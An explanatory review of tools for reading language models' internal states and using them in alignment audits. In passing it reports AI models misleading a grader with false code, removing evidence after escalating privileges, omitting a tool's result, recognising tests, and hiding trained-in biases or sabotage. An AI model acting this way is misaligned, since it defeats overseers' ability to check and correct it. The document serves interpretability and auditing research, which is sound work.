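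A second experiment avoids this problem. It followed an audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had used a macro against instructions and added a line of code declaring that it hadn't. The NLA's explanations described the line as a trick to mislead the task's grader. To study such reasoning in a simpler case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but gave it a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one.

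The NLA's explanations mentioned that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five explanations of the formula's last token and averaged the resulting vectors. Adding this average at that token made Opus give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. The edited explanations contained no instruction to write odd numbers, so a simple push towards particular words can't explain the result.

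This is better evidence that the NLA had described what the model believed, but a vector for "penalty" might instead make a model more obedient in general, and here obeying the user meant giving an odd number. Researchers could test this by rewarding odd numbers as well as asking for them. If the edit changes what the model believes about the reward, odd numbers should then become less likely, whereas general obedience would keep them common. The experiment is also fragile, because small changes to the prompt affect whether Opus gives even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

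### A tool that gave the wrong answer

Researchers can also check whether a second method, with different weaknesses, leads to the same explanation. In one of Anthropic's tests before the release of Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's different result, although its system prompt included an instruction to report results accurately.

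According to the NLA, the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then returned to that answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result. Both influenced the reported answer, the first more strongly. An attribution graph is calculated from features, so it can't contain an invented explanation the way a verbalizer's output can. Its agreement with the NLA is therefore good evidence that the model had calculated the answer in advance.

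The graph doesn't show whether Opus was being deceptive, because it traced where the number came from and not why Opus failed to mention the tool's result. The NLA's explanations did refer to deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Opus had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to hide it. That interpretation is reasonable, but it depends on the NLA alone. The researchers also found strong agreement between NLA explanations and sparse-autoencoder features, but the explanations were often more specific than the features, so the features could confirm only part of their content.

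### Making a test look less like a test

Models sometimes recognise that they are in a safety test, which makes their good behaviour there less reassuring. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. However, the NLA's explanations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

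Because nobody can observe what Opus believed, researchers can change something that should affect the belief and see whether the NLA's explanations change too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a grader check the explanations for signs that the model thought it was being tested. If the grader found one at any of the 50 tokens, they counted the whole transcript as showing awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. A separate grader looked for awareness that the model had stated openly.

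They then tried three manipulations:

- **Tests and real use.** They compared 16 evaluations with real conversations. Only 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. NLA-measured awareness was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never said that it was in a test.
- **Steering.** They made a vector from the difference between a prompt telling the model that it was in a test and a matched prompt that didn't. Adding the vector raised NLA-measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness on all six.
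- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the user's prompts in 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. Awareness stayed the same or fell in all 11, though several of the falls were small enough to be chance.

The percentages are useful only for comparing awareness between conditions. They are not calibrated, so a figure of 20% doesn't mean that the model gives a 20% probability to being in a test, or that it believes this in 20% of conversations. One reason is that the figure depends on how many tokens the researchers sample from each transcript. Suppose the grader flags 1% of explanations, independently of each other. For the same model, about 10% of transcripts would then count as aware with 10 tokens per transcript, 39% with 50, and 87% with 200.

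The figure can also be too low. In the blackmail test, the model wrote that it was in a test more often than the NLA indicated. The 50 tokens came from responses several thousand tokens long, so they could easily miss the relevant passage, but even the explanations of tokens right next to such a statement didn't mention a test. The false-alarm rate of 2 out of 50 is a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, so an evaluation with awareness just above 5% is not clearly different from ordinary use.

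The three manipulations are more convincing together than separately. Rewriting the prompts can't show whether the model's internal state is a belief about testing or only a response to artificial wording. The steering vector avoids this problem because it came from telling the model about a test. But the verbalizer may then just be describing the vector the researchers added, which is easier than detecting a belief that arose on its own.

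It is harder still to tell from an activation whether something affected the model's output. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square beside the correct option in the first 30 and beside a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square to see whether its answer changed. A judge who saw only the NLA's description then had to say whether the square had influenced Qwen. Scores on this test stopped improving after 100 rounds of the NLA's training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar set-up, but asked only whether the squares marked correct answers, which is a fact about the text.

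Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and other activation-based methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. An operator who wants to know whether a hint in the prompt affected the model's behaviour would do better to remove the hint and run the model again.

### A model that marks its tests with a symbol

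The manipulations show whether evaluation awareness goes up or down across many conversations, but not whether the NLA is right about any one conversation. To check that, researchers need a model organism, a model they have trained to have a known trait. A trait such as a Taboo model's secret word is always present, which makes it fairly easy to score. Evaluation awareness is harder to score because it varies from prompt to prompt.

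Asking a model afterwards whether it was being evaluated doesn't reliably show whether it had already noticed, because the question may prompt it to notice something it had missed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards, but mentioned being in an evaluation without being asked only 2.3% of the time. The figures for the earlier Opus 4.5 were 12.5% and 11.0%.

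Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without saying so in words. They began with 164,470 invented documents about a company whose "X100" models behave this way. After training on these, Qwen used the symbol but wrote at length about whether to use it. Another model edited those discussions out, and the researchers trained Qwen to prefer the edited versions. Finally, they told it in the system prompt that it was an X100 model, and measured how often it used the symbol:

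| Prompts | No further information | Told it is a test | Told it is not a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The model's use of the symbol depends on what it has been led to believe about testing. But it used the symbol mostly for questions that look like exams, and rarely for the suspicious scenarios in safety tests. In tasks where it acted as an agent, it seldom used the symbol even when told it was being tested.

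Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They tested linear probes, the J-lens and activation oracles, all built on the original Qwen, so none of them had learned what the symbol meant. The scores give the chance that a method ranks a random case with the symbol above a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing. Each column shows the best version of a method, using activations from just before the model began its reasoning:

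| Prompts | Linear probe | J-lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Even these scores are somewhat inflated, because they come from the best of ten probes, 22 J-lens readouts and 18 ways of questioning the oracle. The BBH scores are also suspect because the puzzles begin with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with a score of 0.97. No method did clearly better than guessing on Triggers, one of two sets of prompts made for studying evaluation awareness.

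The model usually made the same choice when the researchers reran a prompt, so the methods' poor results can't be explained by the choice still being undecided. But the symbol may reflect a question's format more than a belief about testing. If so, a method that looks for the belief would be correct when its result differs from the symbol. Donnelly and colleagues didn't test NLAs, so we don't know whether they would do better on this model.

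### The same habit, trained in different ways

A method may find a planted trait only because of how the trait was planted. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms, which are models with a planted trait, from two small open models of about a billion parameters each. They gave each one of three harmless traits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each trait and adjusted the training so that nearly all models with the same trait showed it about equally often.

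How often a habit was identified varied with how the model had acquired it. Most model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known trait, acquire that trait through extra training after the model is finished. For models trained this way, an investigator who used an activation oracle without knowing the habit identified it 41.1% of the time on average. When Szablewski and colleagues instead worked the habit into the model's original preference training, the average was 10.8%.

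Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 "students", each a fresh model from the other family trained on the answers of a model that already had the habit. Students of the trained organisms averaged 16.3%. Those whose teachers had learned from pairs of better and worse answers were the hardest to interpret, at 5.6%. Steering, the logit lens and the J-lens also tended to do worse on the students tested. They suggest that the usual training texts are stylistically unnatural and leave traces that make an organism easy to interpret, whereas a student learns from its teacher's ordinary answers.

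Chance in training probably doesn't explain these differences, since changing the order of the training data had little effect. A common way to make an organism more realistic is to mix unrelated text into its training data, but doing this in equal parts sometimes made the habit harder to find and sometimes easier.

The models are tiny and the habits trivial, so the percentages may not carry over to frontier models. The warning still applies to the Taboo models, and to the single model organism whose hidden motive NLA-equipped auditors found. A habit a model picks up by accident in ordinary training might be as hard to find as the students' habits. Most of the successes also relied on comparing the organism with the model it came from, and the operator of a frontier model often has no version without the habit to compare it with.

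### Trademark or copyright

An operator who reads an explanation also needs it to rule out similar explanations that are false. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on an open NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. He had the NLA's own reconstructor judge competing explanations. For an explanation c of an activation h, the score is

s(c) = cos(AR(c), h)

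which is higher when the vector rebuilt from c points in nearly the same direction as h. The reconstructor is a generous substitute for a human reader, since it trained with the verbalizer and can compare each explanation with the real activation.

Denamganaï first compared the NLA's explanation of each of 40 conversations with eight explanations of other conversations. The right explanation won all 320 comparisons. He then had another model change one claim in each explanation and leave almost everything else as it was. For one conversation about trademark compliance, the model only changed "trademark" to "copyright". The original explanations beat these altered versions only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, the margin of error runs from 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with guessing. Versions with two or four false claims were about as hard to reject.

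The reconstructor picked out the right activation from among 40 in 94.9% of cases using the altered explanations, compared with 95.0% using the originals. Accuracy barely changed because making one claim false increased the angle between the rebuilt and real activations by only 0.06 degrees on average. Lightly rewording an explanation without making anything false increased the angle by 1.78 degrees, so the reconstructor was more sensitive to harmless rewording than to a false claim in otherwise unchanged wording.

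A private code is an unlikely cause, because explanations remained nearly as useful for reconstruction after an outside model reworded them. Denamganaï attributes the problem to the training objective, which compares each rebuilt activation with a single target and does not require an explanation to exclude false alternatives. Šekrst and Geld reach the same conclusion by philosophical argument.

However, the experiment may underestimate the NLA. Denamganaï assumes that the original explanation is true, but NLAs often make false claims about the text. When the original claim is already false, there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to favour it over the altered one. Suppose the reconstructor favours a true claim over a false one 70% of the time, and picks at random when both are false. If half the original claims were false, the originals would win 60% of the time overall. Checking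 each original claim against the conversation before altering it would fix this. The experiment also tested only one NLA, and only on claims about the text, so it doesn't show how well the NLA would distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the model plans to correct the user".

Denamganaï proposes making such comparisons part of the training. A common loss for this purpose is

L = max(0, γ − s_true + s_false)

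where γ is the lead that the true explanation should have. With γ at 0.10 and scores of 0.920 for the true explanation and 0.919 for the false one, the loss is 0.099. Training would continue to push the scores apart until the true explanation led by 0.10. But someone has to know which explanation is true, so this training could use only claims with known answers, and it might not improve the NLA's claims about anything else.

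### How sure an oracle is

No operator can run all these checks on every answer, so it would help if a verbalizer could indicate which of its answers to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested five ways of getting a confidence score from an oracle. The tests used Taboo models with 20 possible secret words, four oracles of 8 to 27 billion parameters, and 6,000 questions for each combination of method and oracle.

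A confidence score is calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, Torrielli and colleagues sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose an oracle gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 60% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 30% confidence and gets 20% right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.22.

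A low ECE isn't enough, because an oracle that always gave its average accuracy as its confidence would have an ECE of zero. The researchers therefore also measured separation, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. The ranges below cover the four oracles:

| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy | ECE | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
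| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

The confidence scores that the oracles wrote down were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher scores on average when it was wrong. The oracles did contain some information about their own reliability. The probability they assigned to the label "very high" when asked the same question separated right and wrong answers reasonably well.

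Scoring a list of candidates was the best method by far. Most wrong answers in free text named none of the 20 words, and were often generic words such as "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of those cases, scoring the candidates found the right word, so the oracle had information that its written answer left out. When candidates were scored, at least 90% of the more confident half of each oracle's answers were right. This task is a kind of discrimination test, and the oracles did far better on it than the NLA's reconstructor did with trademark and copyright. However, telling "moon" from "leaf" is much easier than spotting one false claim in a long explanation.

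An auditor searching for an unknown objective has no list of candidates, so Torrielli and colleagues recommend sampling the answer 20 times and using the level of agreement as the confidence. Bauer and colleagues similarly kept only recurring answers. A setting called the temperature controls how varied the samples are, and five known secret words were enough to choose a good value for it.

That calibration may not carry over to a model whose traits nobody planted. Torrielli and colleagues tested only Taboo models, which had acquired their secrets through standard fine-tuning. Szablewski's oracles were right less than half as often on students as on ordinary organisms with the same habits. Unless an oracle's confidence falls with its accuracy, an operator who calibrates it on easy organisms will trust it too much on harder ones.

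## What operators need, and whether explanations help them

An accurate explanation doesn't help an operator who can't obtain it or can't find the important sentence in it. Most methods for explaining internal states require access to the model's activations, but an operator who rents a model through a commercial service normally receives only text.

### What each approach requires

| Approach | Access | Preparation | Cost of each use |
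|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations | Labelled examples of one property | Negligible |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | A labelled dictionary for that model and layer | Negligible computing, but someone must interpret the features |
| Activation oracle | Activations | A copy of the model trained to answer questions | One generated answer |
| NLA | Activations | Two copies of the model trained together | About 130 to 500 generated tokens per activation |
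| Intervention | The running model's activations, with the power to change them | A hypothesis to test | At least one more run |
| Self-report | A chat interface | None, or training on verified answers | One reply |
| Redesign | Control of training | Concepts or connections to build in | From almost nothing to 1,000 times the usual computing |

An answer from an oracle is short, but as Anthropic points out, it still takes more computing than producing the activation did.

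Operators who have a model's weights can save storage by keeping only the text and recomputing the activations later. Llama-3.1-8B computes 4,096 numbers per token at each of its 32 layers. At two bytes per number, the activations for a 10,000-token conversation take up about 82 megabytes for one layer and 2.6 gigabytes for all of them, while the text takes up about 40 kilobytes. Operators without the weights can't recompute the activations.

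Each published NLA for an open model reads a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. An operator with a lightly fine-tuned copy of such a model may not need a new NLA. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied these NLAs unchanged to Taboo models, each with its own secret word. The explanations named the model's own secret word at 14–27% of tokens. On text that was identical across models with different secrets, they named another model's word at no more than 2.8% of tokens.

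The operator also has to choose which tokens to explain. Each explanation is 130 tokens long, so explaining every token of a 2,000-token transcript produces 260,000 tokens of text, most of it irrelevant. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million explanations of transcripts that contained a known threat, such as a prompt injection or a lie. On three of their four datasets, only 1–30% of the explanations were related to the threat.

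They looked for a way to pick the right tokens in advance, using little compute. Measures taken from the model's computation, such as how surprising a token was, did worse in 12 of 14 comparisons than a ranker that used only a token's position in the conversation and whether it belonged to the system prompt, a user's message or the reply. On three datasets, explaining 5% of the tokens gave the auditor a relevant explanation 95.8% as often as explaining all of them. That would reduce the 260,000 tokens to 13,000. However, each dataset put its threat in a fixed part of the conversation, and the ranker was trained on labelled examples of the same threats, which an auditor who doesn't know what the threat is wouldn't have.

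### Auditing through an interface

An outside auditor who can only send prompts and read replies can still learn a lot, but asking a model directly about its behaviour works poorly if the model has been trained to deny it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or praising everything that Anthropic's researchers wrote, and then trained them to deny these behaviours. Before the denial training, the models confessed on 9% or 51% of test prompts, depending on how they had acquired the behaviour. After the stronger of two versions of this training, they confessed on only 1–2%.

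An automated investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. With conversation alone, it succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools, which didn't read any activations, raised this to over 50%. They had a second model write many varied prompts and collected the target's responses. In one version, the target wrote the user's messages. The model that praised Anthropic's researchers wrote messages like "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems", which revealed what triggered its behaviour. An ordinary chat window doesn't usually let a model write the user's messages, so an outside auditor would need to negotiate a less restricted interface.

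Activation oracles were the best of the tools that read internal states. In one group of models, they beat conversation alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. They succeeded 88% of the time on opposition to AI regulation, while conversation alone never succeeded. But the prompting tools did better on average across all the models, and the tools that read internal states helped mainly with the easier targets.

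An interface is also enough to find which part of a prompt causes a behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that detects odd behaviour, edits the prompt and reruns the model. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only one of 30 responses contained the error, so the original names had caused it. Such an investigation costs about one or two dollars.

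An auditor without access to a model's internals can't check a state that no prompt controls. For example, if the model behaves well in a test, the auditor can make the test more realistic and see whether the behaviour changes, but can't check whether the model had represented the situation as a test.

### Who reads the explanation

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools often produced the right evidence without helping the investigator. The investigator would use a good tool five or ten times, then go back to ordinary conversation. It struggled to tell relevant features from irrelevant ones, and it sometimes saw the hidden behaviour but mistook it for an ordinary quirk. *AuditBench* adds that the raw output of the tools that read internals was too long and noisy to use. The researchers had to filter the output of both the sparse autoencoder and the oracle in several stages before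 passing it to the investigator.

Those difficulties arose when a language model was the reader, and a person reads far more slowly. The 13,000 tokens in the example above are about 10,000 words for one short transcript.

An oracle's answer is much shorter than an NLA's description, but it depends on the question's wording. The oracle's own confidence figures are uninformative, so reporting how often it repeated an answer would help readers decide which answers to skip.

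How much of this a reader needs depends on what they can check. A researcher with the weights can treat an explanation such as "the model suspects a test" as a hypothesis and check it by steering the model. An auditor who can read activations but not change them can check whether the same claim appears in explanations of neighbouring tokens and compare it with the transcript. A deployer, such as a hospital that has bought a system, can usually do neither. Raw explanations would be risky there because nobody could tell the invented details from the real ones. The hospital needs a conclusion that someone else has tested, and it needs to know how often such conclusions are wrong.

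### Finding a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs help with a whole audit, from the first conversation to the final report. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had first trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases said to be shared by all reward models (the models that score a language model's answers during training). Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but another was to avoid recommending that people see a doctor. The researchers then trained the target to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

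The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it lacked information about the published research on this target. It could exchange messages with the target in every run and, depending on the run, could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search engine for the target's training data. It had to report the root cause of the target's behaviour and as many of the resulting habits as it could find.

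Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. A report won if it established that the target knew its habits matched documented biases of reward models; listing the habits was not enough. Two researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading instructions until Opus's grades agreed with theirs, then kept the instructions fixed for all runs. They had also added credit for evidence from the target's internals, which the earlier instructions had undervalued. That change seems fair, but it is one reason not to compare these win rates with earlier ones.

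The win rates without training data come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research:

| Training data the auditor could search | With an NLA | With a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Won 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% without an NLA | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining data only | No improvement | No reliable improvement |
| All of it | Won more often | No reliable improvement |

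In a typical successful audit without access to the training data, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply, and found text that described this as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits. The researchers had trained both tools only on general text, not on the invented documents.

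When the auditor could search the pretraining data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once, so reading the NLA mostly wasted its time. It did worse when it could search all the training data than when it could search only the pretraining data. It searched the later stages of training because it seemed to assume that misbehaviour comes from them.

NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found. They helped it work out what the habits had in common, which is harder to discover through conversation.

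At a win rate of 12–15%, most audits failed, but an operator can run many. If runs were independent, ten would include at least one win 72–80% of the time, compared with at most 26% for an auditor that wins 3% of the time. The operator would then have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones.

The trial also gave the NLA an advantage. The researchers read a layer just before the middle of the network because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through, the usual depth, mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

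The researchers had also built the NLA from the target, as they would for a real audit, so the verbalizer's weights contained information about the invented paper. Its mentions of reward-model bias could have come from that information instead of from the activation. This matters less here than it does for questions about a country's capital, because the information came from the target's training, and the auditor learned what that training had contained either way. But the text doesn't prove that the target's activation represented reward models when it added the chocolate.

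### Human auditors

The auditor was a model, so the trial didn't measure how much an NLA would help a person. In an earlier version of the same game, in 2025, Marks and colleagues gave the target to four teams of human researchers who didn't know its hidden objective. Three teams discovered it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

Anthropic's later *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single automated auditor solved the game 13% of the time and often failed because it stuck to an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the training data and using interpretability tools were both important to these wins. With three wins out of four, the human teams look much better than a single agent, but four teams are too few to give a reliable rate, and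 a team's investigation takes much more effort than one agent's run.

Larger samples of people are hard to collect because a person who has learned the answer can't play again, and there aren't enough expert auditors to recruit new ones each time. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes the same problem in a game with ten models and a single team of investigators. Agents can repeat the game as often as needed, but they fail in ways people wouldn't, for instance by losing track of a long investigation. Anthropic therefore doesn't draw confident conclusions from agents' results about which tools would help human auditors.

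People still notice things that automated auditors miss. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested a lighter version of its release audit on five models, three of which it had trained to sabotage the company's work without hiding it. An agent held thousands of test conversations with the models and summarised them. A human auditor then classified all five correctly within two hours, but the agent's overall report and average scores would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

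The agent had flagged most of the incriminating conversations individually, but lost the evidence when it condensed them into an overall report. The human found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores. This audit examined behaviour, not activations, but an operator who has a model summarise thousands of NLA explanations could lose the important one in the same way.

### Predicting what a model will do

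An explanation that improves a reader's understanding of a model should help the reader predict what the model will do. Researchers call this simulatability. To test it, they show people a model's answer to one question, ask them to predict its answer to a related question, and measure how much an explanation of the first answer improves their predictions.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that people predicted a model's answers better when they had access to its explanations. They introduced the model to participants as a "robot" that answered yes/no questions, such as whether all birds fly, and explained its answers. Participants had to predict the robot's answer to a follow-up question, even if they thought that answer was wrong. The test used 50 starting questions, each with seven kinds of follow-up.

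Explanations may help weaker readers most. When language models were the readers in the same test, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. The stronger model could already predict many answers without help, so it had less to gain.

A better prediction doesn't show that the explanation is faithful. It may help simply because it contains useful information about the question. Hong and Roth examined this in a second paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), where GPT-5-mini predicted how three small open models would answer questions about a passage. The table gives the change in the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer:

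| Explanation of the first answer | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The single most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The single most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The top-ranked evidence, rewritten by GPT-4o-mini to read better | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| A justification the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The model's chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Fluent writing therefore did little to improve the predictions, which fits the sceptics' view that fluency and accuracy are separate. The chain of thought helped most, but much of its benefit was not specific to the model that wrote it. Llama's chain of thought improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2. Most of the gain probably came from the reader understanding the passage better.

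Explanations from activations have not yet passed a test like this. Karvonen and colleagues built one from their prompt-editing experiments, with Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B as the targets. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a claim such as "renaming the parameters would change this error", then estimated how likely the claim was to be true. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had changed it by 15 or less. The false claims were hard to dismiss because each was a hypothesis the investigating model had chosen to test.

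Opus could also question an activation oracle, read an NLA's explanations or look at a sparse autoencoder's features. None of these tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after another model had spent a night trying to improve how Opus used the tools.

Opus changed its answers because of what it read, but the tools misled it about as much as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour without connecting them. The causal link was explicit in the NLA's text for only 0.6% of the true claims.

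This result is consistent with the auditing trial because the two tasks differed. The auditor was looking for one motive behind dozens of habits and won if the NLA named that motive anywhere, while the predictor needed to know what had caused one response. The researchers also allowed the tools here only to read activations, because changing them would have come too close to running the experiment.

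Training a model to predict the effects of such edits on its own behaviour was more successful, and the improvement carried over to new sources of prompts. An operator would rather have an open-ended explanation, because it could reveal a cause nobody had suggested, but training models to write such explanations gave mixed results.

### Trusting a model too much

Even when explanations help people predict a model, they can make people worse at noticing its mistakes. The best-known experiments on this predate today's language models. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission test questions with advice from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct, but didn't improve the joint performance of people and AI.

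Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, also in 2021, had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. People who could see the inner workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's inner workings were worse at correcting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

Neither experiment used anything like an NLA, and Hong and Roth measured prediction, not whether people accepted wrong answers. We therefore don't know how much a verbalizer's paragraphs would increase misplaced trust. Their fluency and often false details are reason to worry. A study could give operators NLA explanations, some altered to make a false claim about the model's intentions, and count how often the altered ones changed a decision. It should include a group that sees only the transcript, because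 with Opus the tools did no better than the transcript alone.

### Audits before release

Anthropic has been using NLAs in its release audits without waiting for such a study. Bazzani and Mossing describe them as commonly used for this purpose in 2026. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they helped trace the unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence, the NLA's text described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Researchers also used NLAs on Claude Opus 4.8 during its training, and the explanations suggested that the model was sometimes thinking about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its reply mentioned one.

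The audits also use NLAs to judge how far to trust the tests. Anthropic reports that explanations suggested Claude recognised an evaluation on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding. The figure was below 1% for real conversations on claude.ai, and this gap between tests and real use is more informative than any single percentage.

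In all these cases, the developer audited its own models with its own tools. Outsiders can't repeat the work because they don't have the activations. They can practise on the four open models with published NLAs, but they have to take the developer's word for what it found in Claude.

### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires them to design it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly with the tools available, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

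These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Neither article requires an explanation of activations. A provider could probably comply by supplying clear instructions, known error rates and a working way to override the system, and for many deployers these would be more useful than an NLA's text. If a provider supplies generated explanations, the duty concerning automation bias gives it a reason to test them on their intended users, because explanations that lead users to accept more wrong answers would weaken the oversight Article 14 is meant to secure.
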